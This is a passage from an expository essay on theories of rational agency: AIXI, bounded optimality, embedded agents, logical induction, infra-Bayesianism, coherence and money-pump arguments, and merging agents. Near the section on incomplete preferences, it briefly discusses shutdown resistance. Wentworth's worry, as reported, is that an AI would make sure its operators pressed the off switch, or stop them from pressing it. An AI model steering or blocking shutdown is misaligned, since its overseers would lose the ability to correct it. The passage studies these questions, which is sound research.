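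Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments with a probability for each. $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on the machine. Because the definition includes the machine, the time a program spends computing lowers its expected utility whenever the delay matters. A chess program that works through every line of play would eventually find the right move, but it would take perhaps $10^{50}$ times too long, and under tournament rules it would lose on time.

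Russell and Subramanian contrast bounded optimality with an older idea, which the statistician I. J. Good called type II rationality. For each decision, a type II rational agent chooses the best sequence of calculations, taking into account the time they use. But choosing the best sequence is itself a calculation, often harder than the original problem, and the agent would have to choose how to do that calculation too. Bounded optimality avoids this regress because the designer chooses the program once, before the agent starts.

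Their worked example is a machine that reads addresses on letters and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The machine has several decision rules, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from following its advice. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the highest-quality rule that can finish in time. If each second of waiting reduces the reward by a fixed amount, the best program runs the rule with the highest quality after subtracting the reward lost during its running time.

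The problem becomes more interesting when the next letter may arrive at any moment. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive at any time within ten seconds, and the rules have these properties:

| Rule | Running time | Quality | Value if run alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.21 |

The slow rule gives the best advice but is usually interrupted. If all three rules run in order, there is a 50% chance that the letter arrives when only the quick rule has finished and a 30% chance that it arrives after the medium rule has finished too, and the slow rule never finishes. This is worth 0.25, the same as running the medium rule alone, so the quick rule adds nothing. But if the quick rule's quality were 0.3, running it first would raise the value to 0.30, and the best program would prepare a rough answer before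 trying for a better one. AIXI's formula includes no such step, because AIXI never has to act before it has finished computing.

Russell and Subramanian show how to construct the best program efficiently for simple machines like the mail sorter. A chess computer with eight megabytes of memory has $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ possible programs. At least one of them is bounded-optimal, but nobody knows how to find one. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, under which a program may need a machine that is faster by some constant factor to match the best program on hard problems. They construct programs that meet this standard whatever form the time pressure takes.

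By definition, a bounded-optimal agent never needs more computing than its machine has. But its designer may need an enormous amount to find the program, and must also supply the set of environments and their probabilities. AIXI's universal prior could provide both, but it would bring back the problem of choosing a universal computer.

### An agent made of bits

A bounded-optimal program still runs on a machine that nothing in the environment can damage. In 2012, Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed this last separation. They start from a combination of Russell's idea and Legg and Hutter's scale of intelligence, then move the agent's code and memory into the environment, and finally let the environment do the agent's computing. The result is

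$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

The designer chooses $\pi_1$, a string of bits up to a fixed length, and places it in the world. The designer's best estimate of how the world works, $\rho$, gives the probability of each later state $\pi_t$ of those bits. The function $u$ gives the utility of the sequence of states so far, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much each moment counts. The formula no longer includes actions and percepts, because the world can read and write the agent's bits directly.

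Orseau and Ring illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours. The agent begins as a square of cells and gets a utility of 1 at every step while a particular pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so the best starting square is the one that keeps it intact for longest. That square may have to detect gliders and get out of their way. The formula needs no time limit, because the grid determines how much the agent can compute before a glider arrives. AIXI cannot represent this situation, in which the agent can be destroyed like other patterns of cells.

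The theory has few theorems comparable to AIXI's, but Orseau and Ring observe that when an environment contains an agent's code, no agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in every environment. For any agent, some environment detects its code and gives it a reward of 0 forever, while giving every other agent 1. The definition also gives no method for finding the best string, and Orseau and Ring concede that we know far too little about $\rho$, the workings of our universe, to solve the equation.

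Wyeth and Hutter complain that the theory assumes too little. AIXI's formula has one part that learns and another that plans, and we can prove things about each. The theory's formula selects the best square of cells, which might learn and plan or might be a thick wall. Orseau and Ring consider this openness an advantage, since the best agent will reason about itself exactly as much as its surroundings reward. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how such an agent would reason. *Embedded Agency* adds that the definition relies on an extremely intelligent designer who looks at the world from outside, which no agent in the world can do. The same is true of bounded optimality.

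### Betting on what nobody has proved

Mathematics lets us study how a limited reasoner handles uncertainty that comes only from not having done the calculation. For example, AIXI has unlimited computation, so it could work out whether some very distant digit of π is a 7. A person would say the chance is about 10%, which seems right even though the claim is either certainly true or certainly false.

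Giving every mathematical statement a starting probability and updating on each new proof fails in the same way as in the coin example. *Embedded Agency* explains that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory. A computable prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and the probabilities can swing wildly as proofs come in.

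Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces this updating with a market. A share in a claim pays 1 if the claim is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability that the claim is true. The traders are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices.

Suppose the reasoner gives both a claim and its negation a probability of 0.6. A trader can sell one share in each for a total of 1.2. Exactly one share will pay out, so the trader pays 1 and keeps 0.2, whichever claim is true. If the reasoner kept making this mistake, the trader could repeat the sale with new claims and grow richer without limit.

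Classical theory requires that a reasoner's probabilities never allow a sure gain of this kind. A limited reasoner can't meet this requirement, because someone who has proved more theorems can always find a profitable bet. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no polynomial-time trader (roughly, one whose running time doesn't grow too quickly as the days go by) can make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount. They proved that a computable procedure can meet this standard. Each day, the procedure takes a growing list of traders, works out how they would respond to different prices, and sets prices at which they have almost nothing to gain as a group.

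This condition implies that the reasoner's probabilities converge over time and, in the limit, obey the ordinary laws of probability. If no fast trader can find a pattern in the distant digits of π, the reasoner also learns, long before it can compute those digits, to give each a 10% chance of being a 7.

A logical inductor has to run more slowly than the traders it is protected against, because it simulates so many of them. Its guarantees concern the long run and give no useful limit on how many bad prices it will set first. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, by contrast, has a limit on its total error that depends on how complex the truth is. A logical inductor assigns probabilities but has no procedure for choosing actions, so it replaces the learning half of AIXI and leaves the planning half to be worked out.

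### Hypotheses that bid for control

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer consider how an agent should act when it faces a series of decisions. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a program that recommends an action and predicts the reward for taking it. The agent must keep testing hypotheses that predict a higher reward than it otherwise expects, and must follow those whose predictions prove accurate.

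An auction can produce this behaviour. Each hypothesis bids from a budget for the right to choose the action, and the highest bidder pays its bid and receives whatever reward follows. Suppose that, at every step, the agent can take 0.15 for certain or a ticket that pays 1 if some distant digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis bids 0.3 to choose the ticket, and another bids 0.15 to take the certain reward. The first wins the early auctions, but the ticket pays 0.1 on average, so this hypothesis loses an average of 0.2 each time. Once its budget runs out, the second takes over. Small regular allowances let a bankrupt hypothesis bid again later, in case the world has changed, but they shrink fast enough that the reward lost on these later bids becomes negligible.

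Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that such agents come to value gambles like this ticket at their average payoff, even when the outcome is fixed and merely hard to calculate. They also prove a result about which strategies, including cooperative ones, these agents can settle on when they play each other. For these results, a hypothesis only has to specify what to do and predict how well that will turn out. It doesn't have to describe the whole world, or even the other player, so the circular problem of agents that model each other does not arise.

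The agent needs only modest computing time compared with AIXItl, which runs all its competing programs at every move. It can add new hypotheses to the auction slowly enough that its running time grows only slightly faster than that of the hypotheses it tests. The slower it adds them, the longer it may take to find a good one.

The theory loses AIXI's ability to plan. It scores a hypothesis by the reward from the decision that hypothesis controlled, so a hypothesis gets no credit for giving up reward now to put the agent in a better position later. Like logical induction, the theory describes the agent's eventual behavior but not how long the agent takes to reach it. The test-everything rule also assumes that no single test is fatal, the same problem BayesExp's exploration had.

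### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism keeps hypotheses about the world but lets them be incomplete. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed it with Alex Appel, said in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that they devised it for cases where one can't assume the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. In an earlier AXRP interview (2021), she described embedded agency as one of several problems where that assumption can't be made.

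An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each action by its worst expected result over the set. For the coin, one such hypothesis might be that the chance of heads is always between 0.4 and 0.6 but may change from toss to toss. The agent refuses the earlier bet that wins 1 or loses 2, because the worst expected value of betting on heads is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2, or −0.8, and the same is true for tails. If the bet won 2 or lost 1, the worst expected value would be 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1, or 0.2, and the agent would accept. Both decisions are correct, even though the agent never considered the hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair.

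The agent can also learn which of several such sets contains the truth. The aim is to guarantee that, if one of them does, the agent will eventually do about as well as the worst case for that set allows. Kosoy has proved such guarantees for gamblers who repeatedly choose between slot machines, under certain assumptions about the possible sets.

This replaces realizability with the weaker assumption that at least one of the agent's partial descriptions of the world is correct, even if none is complete. The less precise that description is, the weaker the guarantee. If the agent allowed the chance of heads to be anything from 0 to 1, it would refuse every bet it could lose. AIXI averages over possibilities, so it would take a favourable gamble that such an agent turns down.

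Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose models of the world must leave things out, whatever the reason. It does not by itself save computing time. Finding the policy with the best worst-case result can be at least as hard as finding the one with the best average result, and the general theory does not limit how much computing an agent may use.

Wyeth divides approaches to limited computing by whether they assign probabilities to statements the agent has not had time to check. He counts updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts as its earlier self would have wanted, among those that do. He says its best current versions beat all polynomial-time methods but take exponential time themselves. He counts infra-Bayesianism among those that don't, and has come to find it more promising. Its researchers try to invent algorithms and prove that they work, much as a statistician might.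 He worries that a superintelligent agent could have invented better algorithms, in which case our theory would not describe it.

### Agents that have to keep learning

Recent work in machine learning approaches the same problem through the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton put forward in 2024. It holds that the world is always much larger than the agent. If that is right, an agent may never have room for a finished solution, and its best course may be to learn what matters in its current situation and replace that knowledge later.

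Researchers usually impose such limits by hand, for example by capping an agent's memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) wanted a limit that remains however large the agent grows. Like Orseau and Ring, they place the agent inside a world such as the Game of Life, where it occupies a finite number of cells. The world can run any computation, but the agent can only produce behaviour that its cells can compute, so there are always input-output sequences it can't produce.

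Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity:

$$I = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

$K(\text{future})$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the agent's future behaviour, and the second term is the length when the program is also given its past behaviour. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero, because $K(\text{future})$ is already small. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. An agent scores highly only if its future behaviour is complicated and its past behaviour helps to predict it.

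They prove that an agent's capacity sets an upper bound on its interactivity and that more capacity allows more interactivity. Interactivity is uncomputable, so in practice they compare the prediction errors of two copies of the agent's predictor, one that keeps learning and one that is frozen. The agent tries to bring about experiences that the learning copy predicts well and the frozen copy predicts badly. They prove that an agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning.

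That second result follows from the definition of the score, which is zero if the predictor stops changing, because the two copies are then identical. So the proof shows that one can set a goal that rewards endless learning, but not that an agent with some other goal, such as collecting reward in our world, would have to keep learning forever. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could also learn other tasks of similar difficulty, and the measure's importance depends on whether they are right.

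The experiment removes the outside world, so the agent observes only its own actions. A deep network without nonlinear steps learned to produce shifting waves, which were easy to predict briefly but required continual learning to predict for long. It sustained its score, and adding layers raised the score considerably. A network with the usual nonlinear steps soon collapsed into actions with no predictable structure. Since nonlinear networks are far more capable in principle, a limited agent's performance can evidently depend as much on how well it keeps learning as on what it could represent.

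*Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) adds that a long-lived agent's supply of computing may also change. Computing may become cheaper, or the agent may move into a part of the world where its old routines waste computing. The paper suggests giving agents actions that control their own computing, beyond setting how often they decide. It warns that choosing these actions must take much less computing than the decisions they govern, which is the same regress as in Good's type II rationality.

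### Does any of this need AIXI?

In a discussion below *Embedded World-Models*, the part of Demski and Garrabrant's work that deals with these problems, one reader argues that taking limits seriously makes theories like AIXI "irrelevant or useless". The reader's argument starts with the set $S$ of strategies that an agent could actually carry out. Under an ideal theory, the agent should search through $S$ and follow the strategies that do best, but this search takes too much computation to be in $S$. Similarly, Solomonoff's predictor averages over all computable predictors but is not computable, and a logical inductor outdoes all polynomial-time traders but takes more than polynomial time. Any averaging or preference for simplicity that a real agent can carry out is already part of some strategy in $S$. The reader concludes that the ideal theory describes only the extra benefit of doing these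 things at a scale that no agent can reach.

Another reader replies with the example of chess. No program can work through every line of play to the end, but a decent one can look a few moves ahead and then estimate who is winning, and this method plainly derives from the exhaustive search. The critic answers that calling a program an approximation to AIXI does not explain why it works, and illustrates this with π, which can be calculated from many different series. Ten terms of the best-known series give 3.04, while three terms of each part of a formula from 1706 give 3.1416. Both methods approximate π, so the fact that a method does so cannot explain why it is good.

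The critic is right about this, and MC-AIXI-CTW supports the point, since AIXI's formula gave no reason to prefer that program's fast algorithms to AIXItl's search through proofs. The argument applies to some theories of limited agents more than others. Bounded optimality defines its ideal as the best program the machine can run, so the ideal is always in $S$, although the designer's search for it may not be. The auction of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer is almost in $S$, since it needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses.

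Wyeth, who works on AIXI, no longer believes that its theory can deal directly with limited computing power. An agent as powerful as AIXI has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad, so we can't learn from it how to use one well. He tried to design an AIXI that would send a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, and concluded that there was little of interest to say. He still hopes that studying approximations to AIXI may help. He also thinks that critics ask a great deal when they demand a theory of embedded agents with limited computing power, because a complete theory would amount to finding the best program for a given physical machine, which would practically solve AI.

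He therefore treats embedded agents with unlimited computing as a separate problem, which he tentatively calls easier. The separation works for some questions, such as how a robot could learn that radiation reverses its choices. For those questions, the critic's argument gives no reason to reject hardened AIXI's answer.

The separation is less safe for questions about how agents treat each other. Russell and Subramanian describe a result of the game theorist Abraham Neyman about players who repeat the prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds. If their computing is unlimited, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. If each player is a simple machine with fewer internal states than a certain limit, which grows exponentially with the number of rounds, the players can reach an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. The limited players then behave in nearly the opposite way to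 the unlimited ones, and both limited players do better. Anyone who used reflective AIXI to predict how real agents would play this game would first have to show that the agents' computing limits make no such difference.

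## A committee that acts only by unanimous consent

Another argument that capable agents will come to behave like AIXI makes no assumption about how much computing power they have. On this view, if an agent does not maximise expected utility, others can lead it through trades that leave it with less of what it values. Rivals will exploit this fault, or whatever shaped the agent will correct it, so the capable agents we eventually meet will be expected-utility maximisers, as AIXI is.

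The standard illustration is the money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000. Because she values rank, she prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the extra $1,000 matters more to her than the rank. The dean charges her $20 each time to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, the assistant one for the associate one, and the associate one for the full one, which leaves her with her original offer and $60 less.

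With foresight, she would see where the next swap leads and stop at the assistant professorship. So Gustafsson changes the order. The dean first offers to leave her full professorship alone for $20. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post in exchange for it, and if she refuses that too, the assistant post. She knows she would accept the assistant post at the last step, so she would accept the associate post at the step before. She would rather pay $20 and keep the full professorship than end up with the associate post, so she pays for something she already had.

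This shows what is wrong with preferences that go in a circle. Showing that every agent must maximise expected utility would take a similar argument for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" establish this. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) examines the theorems they cite and finds that none of them does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation. The "Dutch book" results, about bets that are sure to lose money, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does rule out policies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions also assume completeness.

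Much therefore depends on completeness, the condition that rules out gaps in an agent's preferences. Thornley distinguishes a gap from indifference by adding a dollar to one of the options. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets the extra dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

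### Pepperoni, mushroom and the veto

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) described an agent that has such gaps but is safe from money pumps. The agent is a committee choosing a pizza. One member, whom we can call Ann, wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms. Ben wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee changes its pizza only if neither objects. It will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both, but it won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse.

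No sequence of trades can leave this committee with its original pizza and less money, so it cannot be money-pumped. That outcome is worse for both members, so at least one trade along the way would have to make Ann worse off, and she would veto it.

Wentworth argued that any agent with finitely many options and preferences that never go in a circle has the same preferences as some committee of utility maximisers with vetoes. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this concerns only what the agent chooses, so it doesn't show that the agent has parts.

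The outcome such a committee reaches depends on where it started. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, whose behaviour depends on who has become rich. A market of tea drinkers and coffee drinkers will give up coffee for tea more readily if past trades have enriched the tea drinkers, and the tea drinkers will not hand their wealth back. He reasoned that evolution and competition weed out agents that others can drain of resources, but saw no obvious reason they would weed out agents whose behaviour depends on the past. He concluded that we could use a committee almost anywhere we now use a single utility function, and guessed that a committee describes people better.

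He left open what happens when the options are gambles. Nau had already answered part of this question in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006). Nau dropped completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and found that a set of expected utilities, rather than a single one, then represents the agent's preferences. This resembles a committee whose members may disagree about probabilities as well as values.

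### What the committee turns down

In 2023 Wentworth announced that he had been wrong. Nobody can drain the committee's resources, but it still passes up sure gains. Soares had convinced him that capable members would make agreements with each other to collect those gains.

A small example shows why. Suppose the committee will receive one of two offers, each with probability 1/2. One offer gives Ann 3 units of utility and costs Ben 1, and the other gives Ben 3 and costs Ann 1. Whichever arrives, somebody vetoes it. The members could instead have settled on a plan in advance:

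| Plan | Ann expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the offer that favours Ann | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the offer that favours Ben | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept whichever offer comes | 1 | 1 |

Ann and Ben both prefer the last plan to the first. If they adopt it, the committee treats these offers exactly as a single agent would if its utility were the sum of theirs.

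Game theorists had already found that avoiding money pumps is a weak requirement for a group. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Games*, proved that players avoid being pumped as a group exactly when their combination of moves can occur in a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a shared signal recommends a move to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring it. The only correlated equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so two defectors can't be pumped, even though both would do better if they both cooperated.

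Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, use themselves as an example of such a committee, choosing pizza toppings. John values pepperoni at 3, mushroom at 2 and anchovy at 1. David values anchovy at 3, pepperoni at 2 and mushroom at 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Each could give up his veto, so that the committee sometimes moves from mushroom to anchovy and sometimes from anchovy to pepperoni.

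The terms of the contract depend on how common the offers are. Suppose that on ten evenings out of a hundred they have mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, and on twenty they have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, John gains 30 in total and David gains nothing, so David has no reason to sign. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a lottery. John gives up his veto for certain, and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his. On average, they then have mushroom on ten fewer evenings, pepperoni on ten more, and anchovy as often as before, and each gains 10.

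The committee then acts on a single utility function, however the coin lands. If David loses his veto, it ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, the committee treats pepperoni and anchovy as tied, with both above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and some third option. An agent without such gaps already acts as if it had a utility function. They conclude that agents able to bind themselves will tend to become utility maximisers, though they present the argument as a sketch for others to make rigorous. They also ask economists who deny that a market acts like one big agent why they haven't got rich by arranging such contracts, which should be profitable.

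### Keeping the agreement

Ann and Ben have to agree before they know which offer is coming. Once the offer that favours Ann arrives, Ben can avoid a loss of 1 by vetoing it. If Ann foresees this, she has no reason to keep her side either. A court could hold them to the agreement, as could a rule change that removed their vetoes.

The prospect of further offers might also be enough. Suppose that after each offer there is a probability $d$ of another, and that one broken promise ends the arrangement for good. Ben then compares a loss of 1 now with an expected future gain of

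$$\frac{d}{1-d}$$

and keeps his word only if $d$ is at least 1/2. Soares thinks that sufficiently intelligent agents would accept whichever offer came even without such incentives, because they would use a better decision theory. That relies on the same kind of disputed reasoning as cooperating with a copy in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

The members also need compatible beliefs about which offer will come. If Ann gives the offer that favours her a probability of only 0.2, she expects to lose 0.2 by accepting whichever comes. If Ben agrees with her about the odds, a lottery can make the deal worthwhile for both. For example, if Ann gives up her veto with probability 1/2 and Ben gives up his for certain, she expects to gain 0.2 and he expects to gain 1. But if Ann and Ben each think the offer that favours the other has a probability of 0.8, no such lottery satisfies both. Wentworth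 and Lorell acknowledge the problem and suggest that bets or insurance might solve it.

They also note that their committee members think ahead when signing the contract but ignore the future when trading. This fairly describes an agent whose preferences a designer or evolution fixed in advance. Members who also thought ahead when trading would need a contract that covered changing circumstances, because the value of holding a mushroom pizza falls as the time left to trade it runs out. The members might also fail to agree on which contract to sign, since many are better than none.

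Shareholders with good lawyers can often meet these conditions, but a body's organs can't renegotiate how they share energy. Soares accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking gains than at avoiding money pumps, but he doesn't expect the most powerful AI systems to be among them. That is plausible for systems that can inspect and rewrite themselves, but it is a claim about what they will be able to do, which no theorem about preferences establishes.

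### The egg, the album and the mule

Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they have no reason to resist being shut down. The proposal fails if capable agents always fill the gaps in their preferences.

In the money pump against gaps, an agent with the egg may swap it for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg. It may then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it has a gap between those too. It has now paid a dollar for an egg it already had, but nothing in its preferences forced either swap. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent would then refuse the egg minus a dollar because it had already given up the egg. The rule never requires the agent to go against its preferences, provided that they are transitive and that it knows which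 trades are coming and can reason backwards from them.

Gustafsson rejects remedies of this kind. Once the egg has gone, he argues, the fact that the agent could have kept it is a sunk cost, and only the options still available should matter. He is asking what rationality requires, whereas Thornley is asking what advanced AI systems will do. An engineer could build a system that follows the rule whether or not philosophers approve of it. (The pizza committee doesn't need the rule, because it would never have swapped the egg for the album.)

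Thornley's rule prevents losses, and Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extends the idea to missed gains. His agent compares whole plans, discards any plan that it likes less than another, and picks freely among the rest. He proves that such an agent neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains, even under uncertainty. Ann and Ben's committee, following this rule, would discard the plan of refusing both offers, because both members prefer to accept whichever comes. It could then pick any of the other three plans without ranking them. So by planning ahead, the committee can stop wasting opportunities without first filling all the gaps in its preferences.

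This assumes that an agent with gaps should judge a gamble before it knows the outcome, which is disputed. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. If you could see inside, you would have no preference between the boxes, however the coin landed. But the left box gives you the same chance of each prize as the right box, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that you should prefer the left box. Their conclusion favours judging gambles by their prospects, as Petersen's agent does.

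Wentworth replied that Petersen's rule only fills the gaps in the agent's preferences at the start, and that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. The table supports this. An agent that accepts only the offer that favours Ann acts as if it gave her utility more than three times the weight of Ben's, and an agent that accepts either offer acts as if it weighted them equally. Wentworth worries that an AI whose plan included its operators pressing the off switch would make sure they pressed it, and that an AI with a different plan would stop them.

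Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it picked the hay arbitrarily and could as easily have picked the water. He also proves that although unforeseen options can close some of an agent's gaps, others always remain.

Wentworth seems right about predicting behaviour after the agent picks a plan. Petersen's point matters before then, because knowing that an agent will act like some maximiser doesn't tell us which one.

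### What Bales would keep

*Will AI avoid exploitation?* (Bales 2023) is the fullest criticism of the argument from exploitation in a peer-reviewed journal. Bales rejects all three of the argument's premises. The first is that someone can exploit any agent that violates one of the four conditions. But nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid even the smallest chance of some disaster, and this agent gets a lower risk of disaster in return.

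The second premise is that advanced AI systems will not be exploitable. Bales points out that successful companies let their boards decide by majority vote. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, like the academic with her three contracts. Boards survive this because running a money pump requires someone who knows the board's preferences and has the right things to trade. Such a person could often make more by lying or by using superior knowledge, and meeting all four conditions doesn't protect against that. Meeting them also takes a perhaps intractable amount of computation, which an agent could use for something more useful.

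These points are weaker against Soares's version of the argument. A committee that turns down good offers is worse off whether or not anyone is trying to exploit it, so it doesn't matter that exploiters are rare. The computation required still matters, because finding every available gain can take more effort than the gains are worth.

The third premise is that it would be informative to learn that an agent maximises expected utility. Bales replies that any behaviour fits that description. Someone who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple might value a banana most at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. The claim becomes informative only when we make assumptions that limit what the agent could plausibly value.

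Bales thinks a weaker argument survives. Pressure to be competent will push AI systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, mostly in common situations and where exploitation is a real danger. To make predictions from this argument, we would need independent evidence about the systems' goals, perhaps from studying how developers train current systems. He recommends using expected utility theory as one model among several.

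AIXI avoids the charge of being uninformative because Hutter specified both its utility function and its prior, but none of these arguments supports either choice. The agent that presses the same button forever, because its prior leads it to expect zero reward if it stops, maximises expected utility, and nobody can pump money out of it. So even if every capable agent had to maximise expected utility, we would have no reason to expect it to share AIXI's beliefs or care about a reward signal.

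The case for expecting capable agents to have a single utility function is strongest when they can foresee their choices and their parts can make binding agreements. If its parts can't make such agreements, an agent might be very capable and impossible to exploit through a series of trades, yet keep turning down offers that would have benefited all of its parts on average. AIXI would be a poor guide to that agent's behaviour, however intelligent the agent became.

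## Alice and Bob share ten cakes: merging two agents into one

Even if the parts of an agent can make binding agreements, they still have to decide what kind of agent to become. Richard Ngo examines this choice with a simple example. Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and each values a tenth cake as much as the first. They have ten cakes, and they want to replace themselves with a single agent that will decide who gets the cakes and make all their later decisions.

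The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that seems to settle what this agent must be like. Suppose that Alice, Bob and the merged agent all meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and agree about every probability. Suppose also that the merged agent is indifferent between two options whenever Alice and Bob both are, and prefers one whenever they both do. Then it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities,

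$$U = w_A U_A + w_B U_B$$

with fixed weights, neither of them negative.

The merged agent is indifferent between two outcomes whenever Alice and Bob both are, so its utility can depend only on theirs. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, the expected utility for Alice, Bob and the merged agent is in each case the average of their utilities for the two. So the merged agent's utility must be a function of Alice's and Bob's for which averaging their utilities across the two outcomes also averages the merged agent's. Only a weighted sum does this, apart from an added constant, which never affects a choice.

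With weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, giving Alice $x$ cakes and Bob the rest scores $4 + 0.2x$. Every cake moved from Bob to Alice raises the score, so the merged agent gives her all ten. If Bob has the larger weight, he gets all ten. If the weights are equal, every division scores 5 and the agent is indifferent between them. Ngo finds all three agents unsatisfactory. Bob would refuse the first, Alice would refuse the second, and the smallest inducement could lead the third to give all of Alice's cakes to Bob.

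### Multiplying instead of adding

In 1950 John Nash proposed that bargainers choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, each measured relative to what that person would get without a deal. If Alice and Bob would each get nothing without a deal, they maximise the product of their expected utilities.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Sum, equal weights | Sum, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Product |
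|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten to Alice | 10 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| All ten to Bob | 0 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Five each | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Fair coin for all ten | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

If Alice could get four cakes without Bob's help, the product would be $(x-4)(10-x)$, which is highest when she gets seven and he gets three. The product also avoids a problem with the sum. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't fix the scale of a utility function, so we could double all of Alice's utilities without changing any of her choices. Doubling them would give her more influence over a sum unless we also halved her weight, but it would double every product and so leave their order the same.

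But an agent that maximises this product breaks the independence axiom. It is indifferent between giving all ten cakes to Alice and giving all ten to Bob, since both score 0. If each option is mixed half and half with "all ten to Alice", the first is still all ten to Alice and scores 0, while the second becomes the fair coin and scores 25. By the independence axiom, the agent should be indifferent between these mixtures too.

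The agent can avoid the coin toss with cakes by giving Alice and Bob five each, but an even split doesn't work in an older example by the computer engineer Wei Dai. One AI system wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the reachable universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise, so an even split is worth nothing to either. An agent that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was likelier to succeed, even if the chances were 51% and 49%. The system with the other goal would therefore refuse to merge, though both might accept a coin toss.

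Writing fairness into a single utility function can keep the independence axiom and von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions, but the merged agent may then overrule a preference that Alice and Bob share. Suppose its utility is the number of cakes Alice gets times the number Bob gets. Five each scores 25, while the coin scores 0 however it lands. The agent would rather throw two cakes away and hand out four each, for a score of 16, than toss the coin, although Alice and Bob both expect more cake from the coin. Overruling their shared preference violates a condition of Harsanyi's theorem.

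### Atlanta, Boston or California

Scott Garrabrant gives up the independence axiom. He calls an agent geometrically rational if it ranks lotteries by a geometric average of expected utilities. For two utility functions with weights $p$ and $1-p$, the score of a lottery $L$ is

$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}_L[U_A]\bigr)^{p}\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_L[U_B]\bigr)^{1-p}$$

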